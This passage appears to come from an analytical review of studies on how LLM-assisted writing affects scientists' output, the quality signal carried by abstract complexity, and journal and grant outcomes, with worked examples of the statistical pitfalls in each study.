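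Readers could easily miss this distinction. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) has a picture caption about AI chatbots as research collaborators and ends with figures on how many scientific messages people send to ChatGPT.

Hao and colleagues also calculated the 3.02 by comparing the average output of scientists with AI papers to that of scientists without any, rather than by measuring changes in output. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so prolific scientists were far more likely to have at least one AI paper. If nine in ten scientists published two papers each, one in ten published 30, and 0.75% of all papers were labeled "AI" at random, the scientists with a labeled paper would average about 19 papers and the others about four, even though AI had no effect on output.

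This figure doesn't depend on a date of adoption, so first-detection timing isn't a problem, but the link between output and the chance of being classified as a user is even stronger. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, which removes some of the bias, but they say they can't fully establish a causal link. The estimate has also changed between versions of the study. Filimonovic and colleagues quote an earlier version as finding 67.4% more publications, not three times as many.

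### Experiments and later data

A randomised experiment would assign LLM use by chance instead of letting researchers choose it. The closest experiment so far is in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The team emailed LLM-written feedback on 15,542 arXiv preprints from early 2024 to their authors and sent nothing for another 15,478. In the following month, authors posted 0.044 revised versions per paper in the first group and 0.039 in the second, a difference of one revision for every 200 papers.

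Wang and colleagues report no result on the number of new papers, and a revision doesn't count as one. They collected each author's preprints from the next twelve months to see whether the feedback led to more LLM use. Among authors with little sign of earlier use, average alpha was 0.150 in the group that got feedback and 0.142 in the other. That difference is too small to tell much about output. Even if going from no LLM text to all LLM text doubled a person's output, a difference of 0.008 would raise the group's output by less than 1%.

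Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy found in *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) that ChatGPT use in preprints was higher in countries where access was prohibited, probably because demand for help with English was greater there. A natural experiment based on national restrictions therefore can't treat researchers in those countries as non-users. Filimonovic and colleagues suggest using differences in universities' access policies instead. If a university gave departments paid access in a random order, researchers could compare output between departments without detecting LLM use.

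Few estimates cover the period after June 2024, when models became able to do much more than edit text. The main ones are the 2025 figures from Filimonovic and colleagues and the submission totals from Qi and colleagues, and neither can isolate the effect of the newer models. Isolating it will get harder because the comparison group of non-users is disappearing. In the feedback experiment, the authors who received no feedback had previously shown little LLM use, but a year later their average alpha was above the 0.1 that the *Science* study used to flag a paper.

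### The estimates side by side

| Source | Design | Period | Size | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kusumegi and colleagues, original arXiv estimate | Before and after first flagged paper, against authors never flagged | 2022 to June 2024 | 36.2% | Dating of adoption inflates it |
| Kusumegi and colleagues, reply | Excess over random flags at the same rate | 2022 to June 2024 | 13%; 20% at the strict threshold | Real flags may be concentrated on certain authors |
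| Kusumegi and colleagues, reply | Authors flagged in 2023, before and after | Early 2022 and early 2024 | 17.3%; 25.1% at the strict threshold | No control group |
| Kusumegi and colleagues, reply | Controls include future adopters | First flags from January 2023 to March 2024 | 7% | Later adoption lowers it, uneven flagging raises it |
| Kusumegi and colleagues, reply | Last quarter's LLM use and this quarter's output | ChatGPT years | About 5% if all papers were flagged | Busy periods may explain both |
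| Filimonovic and colleagues, first version | Marker words, matched non-users | 2021–2024 | 15% in 2023, 36% in 2024 | More papers make a marker word more likely |
| Filimonovic and colleagues, later version | Same, with a different model | 2019–2025 | 19%, 42% and 72% in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Same |
| Liu and colleagues | Change in LLM text and change in output | 2021–2024 | 0.25 to 0.34 papers over two years for a 0.102 rise in LLM share | Heavy workloads may lead to LLM use |
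| Qi and colleagues | Trend in total submissions | 2016 to August 2025 | About 13,000 more arXiv papers a month than the earlier trend | No measure of LLM use |
| Hao and colleagues | Average output with and without AI methods | 1980–2025 | 3.02 times as many papers | Measures AI as a research method, and prolific authors are likelier to count as users |

### Adopters, causes and totals

Researchers who take up LLMs probably post more papers afterwards, relative to other researchers. The preprint estimates that deal best with the dating problem are 7%, 13% and 17%, and their errors have different causes. All three are compatible with an increase of about a tenth, which for an average arXiv author in the study is one additional paper roughly every four years. The much larger figures for journal articles could mean that social scientists gain more or that newer models help more, but much of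 the difference could also come from how the journal-article study identifies LLM users.

The pre-ChatGPT tests show that a method gives roughly zero when flags have nothing to do with LLM use, but they can't show whether LLMs cause the extra papers. People might adopt an LLM because they have a lot to write, and the tests can't capture this because there was nothing comparable to adopt before ChatGPT. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, also treat the link between LLM adoption and output as observational. Faster writing probably leads to some extra papers, but no study has yet measured how many.

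A gain for adopters doesn't have to increase the total number of papers. Journals often have limited space, so one author's additional article can displace someone else's. If adopters go from ten articles to eleven and non-adopters go from ten to nine, adopters gain 22% relative to non-adopters while the total stays the same. Preprint servers have no such limit, but their totals also depend on the number of authors per paper. The total equals the number of active authors, times papers per author, divided by authors per paper. According to Qi and colleagues, the average arXiv paper had 4.8 authors in 2016 and almost 6.0 in 2025, a rise of about 25%. That is more than the largest rise in papers per author consistent with their data, so arXiv's growth over the decade must have come from more people posting.

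LLMs may also have contributed to that. Someone who posts a first paper because ChatGPT made it possible to write one in English adds to the total but is missing from the author-level estimates for preprints, social science and biomedicine, because those studies include only people who had published before ChatGPT.

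## Writing style as a sign of quality, before and after LLMs

More preprints mean more papers for readers, editors and reviewers to judge, and they have probably always judged partly by the writing. Kusumegi and colleagues argue that LLMs are making writing style useless as a sign of quality. They found that more complex abstracts went with a better chance of later publication among unflagged papers, but a worse chance among flagged ones.

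### Why good writing could signal good research

An editor can't watch a team do its research, but can see how well the team wrote it up. Similarly, an employer can see applicants' education but not their ability. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that education can separate able applicants from less able ones even if it teaches them nothing, as long as the able ones need less time, mental effort or money to get it. If everyone needs the same amount, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing from it.

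Suppose polishing a paper brings its authors 10 units of benefit, because readers take polished papers more seriously, and takes effort equal to 4 units for strong authors and 14 for weak ones. Strong authors gain 6 by polishing and weak authors would lose 4, so only strong authors polish. Readers are then right to trust polished papers, and they keep rewarding polish.

Now an LLM cuts the effort of polishing a paper to 1 for strong authors and 2 for weak ones. Strong authors then gain a net 9 from polishing and weak authors a net 8, so everyone polishes. Readers eventually notice that polished papers are no better than average, and they stop rewarding polish.

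Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) explain in *Undermining Mental Proof* that how much of the signal survives depends on how AI changes the effort polish takes. If AI makes the effort equal for strong and weak authors, polish no longer separates them. If AI only halves the effort, to 2 for strong authors and 7 for weak ones in this example, polish still separates the two groups when it is worth 5, but not when it is worth 10. A signal that takes little effort can therefore still work where little is at stake. A publication is usually worth a lot to its authors, so weak authors have good reason to make a small effort for polish.

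Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a second way writing can be informative, which they call proof of knowledge. People can show that they understand something by doing what they couldn't do without understanding it. It used to be hard to explain why an experiment needed a particular control group without knowing the experiment well. An LLM can now write a plausible explanation from a few notes.

Judging authors by their writing style also led readers to underrate some of them. Polishing a paper in English takes longer for someone who learned English as an adult, so a strong author might need 12 units of effort instead of 4, leave the paper rough, and look like a weak author. An LLM removes that disadvantage. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that losing a signal can sometimes leave people better off, depending on what replaces it.

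### What the study measured

Kusumegi and colleagues did not measure polish. They calculated a writing complexity score for every abstract of at least 100 words:

$$\text{Writing complexity}=1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-206.835$$

This is the Flesch Reading Ease score, a readability formula from 1948, with its sign reversed so that harder texts score higher. Here are two invented sentences of ten words each:

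- "Mice that ate more salt had much higher blood pressure." This has 12 syllables and scores 10.15 + 101.52 − 206.835, or −95.2.
- "Elevated salt consumption substantially increased blood pressure in the mice." This has 20 syllables and scores 10.15 + 169.20 − 206.835, or −27.5.

The sentences mean the same thing, and many editors would prefer the first. The second scores 68 points higher only because its words are longer. Shuffling its words would make it nonsense without changing the score. To raise an abstract's score by 20 points, an author would have to add about one syllable to every fourth word, or about 20 words to every sentence.

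Complex writing is not necessarily good writing. The Flesch formula rates a clear, simple abstract as low in complexity, just as it does a childish one. Coverage of the study often confused complexity with quality. AIChE's interview with the coauthor Mathijs de Vaan, for example, presented the finding for human-written papers as a link between poor writing and poorer research.

The difference matters because the signalling argument holds only if good authors can produce the signal with less effort than weaker ones. That is plausible for polished, clear writing but much less obvious for complex writing, since explaining a hard subject in plain words often takes more work than explaining it in long ones. The positive link between complexity and publication may have nothing to do with effort, because research that needs words like "spectroscopy" could reach journals more often.

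### How large the reversal is

The analysis covers 177,880 preprints from arXiv, 58,958 from bioRxiv and 31,959 from SSRN, all posted from 2023 on. The team checked whether each had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, then estimated how the odds of publication (the probability of publication divided by the probability of no publication) changed with writing complexity.

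On arXiv, each additional point of complexity adds 0.004 to the log odds for an unflagged paper. For a flagged paper, the coefficient is 0.013 lower, or −0.009. A 20-point increase therefore multiplies the odds by $e^{0.08}=1.083$ for unflagged papers and by $e^{-0.18}=0.835$ for flagged ones. The table gives the same calculation for each server, using coefficients from the study's supplement. The estimates control for the preprint's field and the month it appeared.

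| Server | Change in odds per 20 points, unflagged | Flagged | Unflagged, with controls | Flagged, with controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | +8% | −16% | +4% | −4% |
| bioRxiv | +4% | −8% | +4% | −4% |
| SSRN | +17% | −10% | +13% | −6% |

The effects run in the same direction on all three servers, and the team found a similar pattern with a detector trained on an older GPT-3.5 model. But the effects are small. For a group of arXiv papers of which 45% reach publication, abstracts 20 points more complex would predict a rate of 47% for unflagged papers and 41% for flagged ones without controls, or 46% and 44% with controls. An editor who used the complexity of an abstract to guess which papers would be published would have done hardly better than chance, with or without LLMs.

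The controls also remove about three-quarters of the negative effect among flagged arXiv papers, so most of the original 16% came from differences between fields and months. Flagged papers with hard abstracts were more common in fields where fewer preprints reach journals, in later months, or both.

The evidence that the relationship weakens is stronger than the evidence that it reverses. Kusumegi and colleagues report that complexity has a significantly different effect in flagged papers than in unflagged ones in every version of the analysis, but this doesn't test whether the effect in flagged papers is below zero. A rough calculation from the rounded coefficients and standard errors in the regressions with controls puts that effect about two standard errors below zero on arXiv, and between one and two on bioRxiv and SSRN. Chance could easily produce the bioRxiv and SSRN results. The separate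 regressions for flagged papers show clear declines, but they have no controls.

Kusumegi and colleagues also imply a change over time when they write, in their posted version, that LLM use "has reversed the relationship between writing complexity and paper quality". AIChE's article likewise contrasts papers from before and after LLMs. But every paper in this analysis dates from 2023 or later, and the unflagged ones stand in for the earlier period. They are an imperfect substitute, because they include LLM-assisted papers that the detector missed and leave out the human-written papers of everyone who had switched to LLMs. The team cites earlier research that found a positive link between complexity and merit. It could also have measured how strong that link used to be by running the same regression on its pre-ChatGPT preprints, which go back to 2018.

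### Publication by June 2024 as a measure of quality

The main difficulty with the outcome is that earlier preprints had more time to reach a journal. A preprint posted in January 2023 had about 17 months, while one posted in May 2024 had about one. Suppose that flagged papers from early 2023 score −30 on average and half of them have been published in a journal, while flagged papers from spring 2024 score −10 and only a tenth have. Harder prose would then seem to hurt a paper's chances, even though the gap in publication came only from how long the papers had been waiting.

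Controlling for the month of posting solves this problem by comparing papers of the same age. Controlling for field also helps, because economics papers typically take longer to get through review than biology papers. But the measure still doesn't show why a paper is unpublished. A two-year-old manuscript that five journals have rejected looks the same as a good one in its second round of review, or one that was never submitted. Kusumegi and colleagues describe the result for flagged papers as "lower peer assessments of scientific merit", but that description fits only the rejected manuscript.

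Publication is also a crude measure because it counts every peer-reviewed venue equally, from leading journals to those that accept nearly everything. If LLM-assisted papers more often go to less selective journals, the study would overestimate their quality. If their authors now submit to more selective journals and have to wait longer for publication, the study would underestimate their quality.

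Errors in tracing the papers seem less serious. The team looked up arXiv and bioRxiv papers by their permanent identifiers, but had to match SSRN papers by title. It checked 50 unmatched SSRN papers by hand and found that five had appeared in a journal or conference, three of them under slightly different titles. A looser matching rule found about 5% more publications and did not change the pattern.

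Reviews from the ICLR conference provide a check that avoids the waiting problem. Papers for the 2024 conference were due by September 2023, and ICLR publishes reviews even for papers it rejects. Kusumegi and colleagues analysed about 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions, leaving out desk rejections and withdrawn papers. Reviewers could give a paper 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 points, with 5 just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it.

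A 20-point increase in writing complexity was associated with a review score about 0.10 higher in unflagged submissions and about 0.06 lower in flagged ones. This matches the pattern on the preprint servers, though the papers and the measure are different, so that pattern is unlikely to be merely an artefact of publication delays. The differences are again tiny; 0.06 is about a sixteenth of the step from just below the threshold to just above it. Reviewers of the same paper also tend to agree somewhat, so 28,000 reviews provide less independent evidence than 28,000 separate papers would.

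### Which features of the prose matter

The Flesch score combines word length and sentence length, and Kusumegi and colleagues also tested the two separately. Syllables per word showed the same reversal in all four datasets, while sentence length showed a much weaker contrast between flagged and unflagged papers. The result is therefore mostly about word length, and "long words" would be more accurate than the "complex writing" used in the coverage.

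The team tried two other features. One was the present participial clause, as in "Output rose, *suggesting* that the tool helped". The other was promotional language, meaning words that praise the research, which the team counted with a standard word list. Both went with a better chance of publication or higher scores in unflagged papers and the opposite in flagged papers. Both were also more common in flagged papers:

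| Papers | Participial clauses, flagged | Unflagged | Promotional words, flagged | Unflagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | 1.08% | 0.48% | 1.64% | 0.97% |
| bioRxiv | 0.81% | 0.37% | 1.52% | 1.03% |
| SSRN | 0.74% | 0.25% | 2.05% | 1.32% |
| ICLR 2024 | 1.19% | 0.69% | 2.11% | 1.55% |

Long words, participles and praise overlap with the detector's marker words. For example, "showcasing" is a participle and "pivotal" is a word of praise. In a flagged paper, these features partly measure how much of the abstract came from an LLM, so they aren't independent measures of style.

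### Why the relationship might reverse

In the example with costs of 1 and 2, everyone polishes, so readers learn nothing from polish. Any small differences in polish that remain are random and should have no relationship with quality. Easy polishing therefore explains why the positive relationship would disappear in flagged papers, but not why it would become negative.

A negative relationship could arise if the LLM did more of the writing in flagged papers with harder prose, or if the authors changed less of what it wrote. For example, suppose there are two kinds of flagged paper. In the first, the authors rewrite the LLM's draft carefully, the abstract scores −30, and 50% reach publication. In the second, they paste the draft in unchanged, the abstract scores −10, and 46% reach publication. Complexity has no effect within each kind, but across the two, 20 more points go with a 15% drop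 in the odds of publication, nearly the whole arXiv effect before controls. The two kinds surely overlap in complexity, so the difference in publication rates would have to be larger to produce the same effect.

The results for individual features fit this explanation. Lin and colleagues found that LLM polishing makes words longer and sentences simpler. Heavy LLM use should therefore show in long words but not in long sentences, and sentence length is the feature whose link to quality barely reverses.

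Better evidence comes from job applications, where researchers could observe the effort behind the text. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a platform that in April 2023 introduced an AI tool for writing proposals. They used Meta's Llama 4 to score how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job advertisement and the submission of the proposal.

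Before LLMs, proposals that took a worker twice as long to write scored about 0.6 points higher. Among proposals written with the AI tool, those that took twice as long scored about 0.7 points lower. This reversal was smaller but remained when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same worker. AI-written proposals averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before LLMs. Presumably the tool's drafts scored so high that workers who rewrote them tended to lower the score.

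Among workers who got the job, time spent on the proposal predicted finishing with a five-star rating almost as strongly after LLMs arrived as before. If high-scoring AI-written proposals tend to take little effort, they should therefore go with worse work, the same reversal as in the *Science* study. Galdin and Silbert did not find this reversal in the ratings. Across all proposals after LLMs arrived, the relationship between score and rating fell to almost exactly zero. But that sample mixes AI-written and other proposals, so a negative relationship in one group could have cancelled a positive one in the other.

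Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform to measure tailoring, meaning how many important words a cover letter shared with the job advertisement. After the tool's launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Among letters written with the tool, the link between tailoring and job offers became slightly negative. Spending 3.2 more minutes editing the AI's draft was associated with a 0.29-percentage-point higher chance of an offer, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Workers may have spent more time on jobs that suited them, so the editing didn't necessarily cause the offers.

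Both studies support the idea that the most impressive AI text can come from the people who put in the least work, but only by analogy. Fitting a letter to a job is different from using long words in an abstract, and Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that employers, even before LLMs, would pay more for correct English and a professional tone. Employers had instead valued evidence that the worker had read the advertisement.

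The job data also differ from the *Science* results. Employers on Freelancer.com couldn't see who had used the tool, and they began to discount tailored letters in general. In letters written without the tool, the link between tailoring and replies fell by 36%. Reviewers usually can't be sure who used an LLM either, so under the signalling model we would expect them to discount complex prose in all papers. Yet complexity still has a positive effect in unflagged papers. The effect may once have been larger, but the study would need papers from before 2023 to show this. Another possibility is that reviewers never relied on complexity, because they read the whole paper, and the positive link reflects the kind of research that uses long words.

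Heavy LLM use may explain the reversal, but so could reviewers who dislike prose that sounds like ChatGPT and mark a paper down for it, even when the research is sound. Their dislike would also affect the results for long words, participles and praise more than those for sentence length. Publication and ICLR scores both depend on people who have read the text, so neither measure can separate weak research from an irritating style.

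The authors' first language could also matter. Researchers in East Asia use LLMs heavily for their English, and their papers may do worse in review for other reasons, such as coming from less well-known institutions. If their flagged abstracts also have the longest words, complexity would seem to lower the chance of publication even if it had no effect. Kusumegi and colleagues split their data by Asian and white names and confirmed that flagged papers had higher complexity scores in both groups, but they did not repeat the publication analysis for each group.

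Human-written papers wrongly flagged as LLM-written, on the other hand, probably make the reversal look smaller than it is. The detector is most likely to wrongly flag people who naturally write in long, LLM-like words. Their papers, like other human-written papers, should be more likely to be published when they use longer words, and this pulls the estimate for the flagged group upwards.

The regressions only include whether a paper was flagged, although the team has each paper's alpha. Comparing flagged papers with similar alphas would be a simple way to test whether heavier LLM use causes the reversal. If it does, the negative effect of complexity should shrink towards zero in that comparison, though probably not all the way, since alpha is noisy for a single abstract and doesn't measure how carefully the authors checked the result.

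Kusumegi and colleagues write that their results confirm that complex LLM prose "often disguises weak scientific contributions", which goes further than any of this evidence. If complex prose had hidden weak work from reviewers, the papers with the most complex prose would have done better in review, but they did slightly worse. Such prose may be more effective at misleading people who read only the abstract, such as someone looking through a day's new preprints, but the study has no data on how those readers judged the papers.

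## Whether the additional papers are weaker

Even if LLM-assisted papers fare worse on average, the extra papers, those that wouldn't have been written without an LLM, may not be the reason. The average would also fall if weaker authors used LLMs more, or if LLMs lowered the quality of papers that would have been written anyway. Studies of flagged papers can't measure the extra papers directly, because a detector can't distinguish the two kinds.

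### Publication odds of flagged papers

Kusumegi and colleagues found that flagged preprints were less likely to have reached a journal or conference by June 2024. The gap widened as the prose became more complex, because complexity went with better odds of publication in unflagged papers and worse odds in flagged ones. The regressions give the gap at a complexity score of 0, which is very complex prose on a scale that runs from about −75 to 25 in the study's charts. The last column below shows the gap at −20.

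| Server | Odds of flagged papers at a score of 0 | With controls for field and month | With controls, at a score of −20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | −35% | −21% | −14% |
| bioRxiv | −19% | −8% | 0% |
| SSRN | −35% | −18% | −2% |

At −20, the gap almost disappears on two of the three servers. On arXiv, flagged papers have 14% lower odds of publication, so if 45% of unflagged papers are published, about 41% of flagged ones are.

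Extra papers alone probably can't explain even that gap. Suppose adopters would have posted ten papers without LLMs, each with a 45% chance of publication, and LLMs raise output by about a tenth, adding an eleventh. To pull the average down to 41%, the eleventh paper would need a chance below 5%. If output had really risen by 36%, a chance of about 31% for each extra paper would be enough. If the extra papers can't explain the whole gap, the rest must come from differences between authors or from what LLMs do to papers in general. The regressions can't separate these because they don't compare papers by the same author.

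### Submissions to *Organization Science*

A journal's records include the papers it rejected, so they are better evidence on weak work than published articles are. Gartenberg and colleagues, all editors at the management journal *Organization Science*, analysed its 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. They scored each abstract with Pangram, a commercial neural-network detector of AI text. The score combines the detector's confidence with its estimate of how much of the text involved AI, so a score of 70% doesn't mean AI wrote 70% of the words.

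The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release. Most authors hope for an invitation to revise, because journals like this one rarely accept a first version. The last column, calculated from the journal's counts, leaves out papers that had no decision yet.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Invited to revise, among reviewed papers with a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
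| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 22.6% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 24.5% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 15.3% |

Papers with light AI use did at least as well as those with almost none. Papers above 30% AI use did clearly worse, and most of the difference came from desk rejections, before any referee saw the papers. The editorial reports that desk rejections rose by nearly 30 percentage points above that threshold, but that figure fits only the band with the most AI use. Pooling the bands on each side gives desk-rejection rates of 62% above the threshold and 43% below it, a difference of 19 points.

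The 3.2% in the top band is also somewhat too low. About a third of the reviewed papers in that band had not yet received a rejection or an invitation, compared with 6% in the lowest band, presumably because heavily AI-written papers are more recent. This hardly affects the desk rejection rates, because desk rejections come quickly. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers from the same quarter, moving from an AI score of 0 to 1 was still associated with a 27-percentage-point higher chance of desk rejection.

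Some papers in the lowest band probably involved AI too. In a check of 230 full manuscripts, the editors found considerable AI text in the body of some papers whose abstracts had low scores. Their presence in that band should make the differences between the bands look smaller than they are.

### Whether AI caused the growth in submissions

Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The earlier period includes the first year of ChatGPT, so the rise since its release could be larger.

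Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the growth to AI, because submissions with little AI text fell while those with more rose. But the same pattern would appear if the growth had another cause. Suppose submissions rise from 100 to 142 only because there are more researchers, and 40% of all authors start writing with AI. The journal then gets 85 human-written papers, down from 100, and 57 AI-assisted ones. AI-assisted papers make up all of the growth, although AI brought in no additional papers.

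The editors' comparison of business schools is more informative. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by their publications in a list of leading journals that includes *Organization Science*. Some schools then published much more in those journals, which suggests that they reward publishing there. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 such schools with 48 that had similar earlier records but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions from the responsive schools rose by about 1.2 a year per school relative to the others.

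These relative gains are the closest thing in the journal's data to a group of extra papers. More than half of them were in the 15–30% band, where papers do well, and only about an eighth were above 70%. If the extra papers fared like the average paper in their band, editors would desk-reject 48% of them and invite revisions of 9.5%, slightly worse than the 43.7% and 11.9% for papers with almost no AI text. The editorial doesn't give the actual decisions on these papers, and its authors warn that their measure of incentives is noisy. Still, this estimate doesn't fit well with their description of AI-based writing "flooding" the journal with low-quality papers.

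### Who uses AI, and what counts as good writing

Heavy AI use was most common among teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries. According to the online appendix by Gartenberg and colleagues, about 5% of other teams' abstracts scored above 70% on the AI detector Pangram, and the share for these teams was about four percentage points higher. Detector bias doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Pangram gave both groups nearly the same scores before ChatGPT was released. Teams that had often submitted to the journal before were slightly less likely to use AI heavily and slightly more likely to use it lightly.

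The editors measured writing quality mainly by Flesch Reading Ease, which fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. They treat this fall as a decline in quality, so an abstract full of long words counts as badly written, although the *Science* study treats such prose as a traditional sign of merit.

Gartenberg and colleagues added eight further measures. AI text had more jargon and more abstract nouns such as "operationalization", and three other readability formulas also rated it as harder to read. Those formulas provide little independent support, because they too depend on the length of words and sentences. On the remaining measures, AI text did better by the editors' own standards, with less passive voice, less hedging and more specific details such as numbers. Neither the original measure nor the eight new ones assess the quality of the research.

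*In defense of more and better AI in the production and review* (Thiel, 2026) objects that Flesch scores reflect Anglo-American taste. Jana Thiel, of EDHEC Business School, points out that scholars trained in German or French traditions may write dense prose about good ideas. Thiel also highlights a result that the editors discuss only briefly. The chance of desk rejection was 32 points higher for teams outside English-speaking countries, even after accounting for AI use, while going from no AI text to all AI text added only 19 points in the same analysis.

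Thiel is right that a low Flesch score doesn't show weak research. But differences in Flesch scores can't explain much of the 32-point gap, because papers whose abstracts were one standard deviation easier to read were only 2.3 points less likely to be desk-rejected. The gap might come from how authors build an argument, as Thiel suggests, or from their topics and methods, but the journal's data can't separate these explanations.

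### Comparing authors with themselves

Thiel's strongest point concerns a footnote in which the editors compare papers by the same author. Across 2,447 submissions from first authors with at least two papers, moving from no AI text to all AI text was associated with a 25-point higher chance of desk rejection. Among papers by the same author, the difference was 5.5 points and not statistically significant. Thiel concludes that the effect "disappears entirely" and that what matters is who uses AI heavily.

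The estimate is too imprecise to justify the word "entirely". Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 17 points, so AI use could still hurt a paper noticeably. The interval does rule out the original 25 points as the effect of AI on a given author's papers, unless authors use AI mainly on their better work. They may just as well use it mainly on their weaker papers, in which case even the 5.5 points would overstate the harm.

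These authors' abstracts were almost one standard deviation harder to read when AI had written everything, yet their rejection rate hardly changed. Hard prose is therefore unlikely to be the main reason editors reject AI-written papers.

Gartenberg and colleagues reply in the footnote that the journal gets too many AI submissions whichever explanation is right. This is a fair point about the journal's workload. Suppose one author gets half of their papers past the editor and another gets a tenth, and an LLM lets only the second author submit twice as often. The extra submissions are weak, although AI has made no paper worse. The author comparison can't show this because it leaves out people who submitted only once and, for everyone else, removes the differences between authors that make the extra submissions weak.

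Thiel also questions the 30% line, which the editors chose by judgment, and suspects that many good papers fall between 30% and 70%. The regressions use the continuous score, so the link between AI text and rejection doesn't depend on that line, though the claim of a "sharp divide" at 30% does. Thiel offers no data on papers in that range, but about one in seven of those that received a decision after review were invited to revise.

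Reviewers also use AI, which makes their verdicts a less certain measure of quality. More than 30% of recent reviews contained some AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's habits, and found that AI-written reviews dealt more with theory and less with data. They found no clear link between AI text in the reviews and rejection, and think editors probably ignored the weaker reviews. Thiel takes the same result as a mild argument for organised AI reviewing. The result doesn't strongly support either view, since its confidence interval runs from about −8 to 17 points.

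### Published articles in health informatics

LLM use looks much less damaging in published articles. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics papers. Its classifier, trained on human-written abstracts and LLM rewrites, divided the papers published after ChatGPT's release into LLM-assisted and other papers.

The LLM-assisted papers appeared in journals with higher impact factors, meaning journals whose articles attract more citations on average. The papers had fewer total citations, but they were also newer, and they received no fewer citations over a fixed period after publication. Their first authors more often worked outside English-speaking countries.

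This is good evidence against the idea that LLM-assisted writing always means a paper is poor, but weak evidence about whether the extra papers are worse. Every article in the sample had passed peer review. If LLMs doubled the number of bad submissions and editors rejected all of them, the published articles would look as good as before. At *Organization Science*, few published papers had abstracts with much AI text because most such submissions were not accepted. Feng and colleagues also did not adjust for country or topic when comparing the groups, so a change in who publishes, and on what, could produce some of the results.

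### Research grants

Grant proposals allow a better comparison because researchers can follow the same scientist from proposal to funding to papers. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers all proposals, funded or not, that two large American universities submitted to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) from 2021 to 2025. It also covers the public abstracts of all grants that the two agencies awarded. It estimates alpha for each abstract with the same mixture method as the *Science* study.

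At NIH, a scientist's proposals were more likely to be funded when they contained more LLM text. An increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile of LLM use was associated with a chance of funding 4 percentage points higher. Among funded NIH grants, the same increase was associated with about 5% more papers. At NSF, LLM use had no significant association with either funding or papers.

The 5% increase at NIH didn't clearly extend to the most cited papers. When Qian and colleagues counted only papers in the top 5% or top 1% by citations, the association weakened and was no longer significant. Of all the results, this comes closest to testing whether the extra papers are weaker. If they were as good as the rest, the number of highly cited papers should also have risen by 5%.

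However, this test is weak. If grants would otherwise produce 1,000 papers, 50 of them in the top 5%, then 50 extra papers of ordinary quality would add only two or three at that level, a difference that is easy to miss. The papers also come from the first one or two years of each grant, when the most important results may not be out yet. Given these findings, the extra papers could be weaker than average or of ordinary quality.

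LLM use may also affect which ideas scientists propose. Qian and colleagues measured how close each award's abstract was in meaning to those of grants the same agency had funded the year before. Projects whose abstracts contained more LLM text were less distinctive, by about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards. To check whether wording alone explained this, the team had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewriting barely changed their distinctiveness, so the ideas themselves seem to have been closer to recent work. However, scientists may use LLMs more when writing safe proposals than unusual ones.

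### Why faster work could mean less careful papers

*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical model of why researchers might put less work into each paper. Duede, Gross and colleagues assume that LLMs speed up some research tasks, and their argument applies even if the LLM does those tasks as well as a human expert. When research is faster, each week spent improving one paper delays more new work than it used to, so researchers have a reason to stop improving a paper sooner and move on to the next.

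A much simpler version shows how this works. Suppose a paper takes $s$ weeks to reach a complete draft, and its value after $t$ more weeks of refinement is $\sqrt{t}$, so that each added week helps less than the one before. A researcher who wants the most value per week chooses $t$ to maximise

$$\frac{\sqrt{t}}{s+t}$$

The best choice is to spend as long refining a paper as drafting it ($t=s$). If a draft takes four weeks, the researcher refines it for another four and finishes six papers in 48 weeks, each worth 2. If an LLM cuts the drafting time to two weeks, the best refinement time also falls to two weeks, and the researcher finishes 12 papers worth about 1.4 each. The researcher uses the time saved on drafting to write more papers, and also spends less time refining each one.

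In this example, all 12 papers are weaker, not only the six additional ones, so looking for a separate group of bad extra papers would miss most of the decline. The total value still rises, from 12 to 17, but referees have twice as many papers to read, and each is worth less of their time.

The result depends on what researchers are rewarded for. A school that counts publications encourages researchers to refine each paper less, as in the example, but someone whose career depends on one outstanding paper would have little reason to do so.

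Duede and colleagues also predict that researchers will become more selective about which projects they publish if LLMs mainly help them find promising ones, because better ideas are waiting. If LLMs mainly help them publish data they already have, researchers will become less selective, since a minor result takes less work to write up. The writing help that researchers got from LLMs in 2023 and 2024 seems closer to the second case. In their model, a useful tool can lead to weaker papers, but the evidence from journals and grants doesn't yet show that researchers are refining their papers less.

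### What LLM users read and cite

If LLM users were simply hurrying, we might expect them to reuse familiar references. Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite, though the changes in what authors cited varied by server:

| Server | Books cited | Median age of references | Citations received by the works cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
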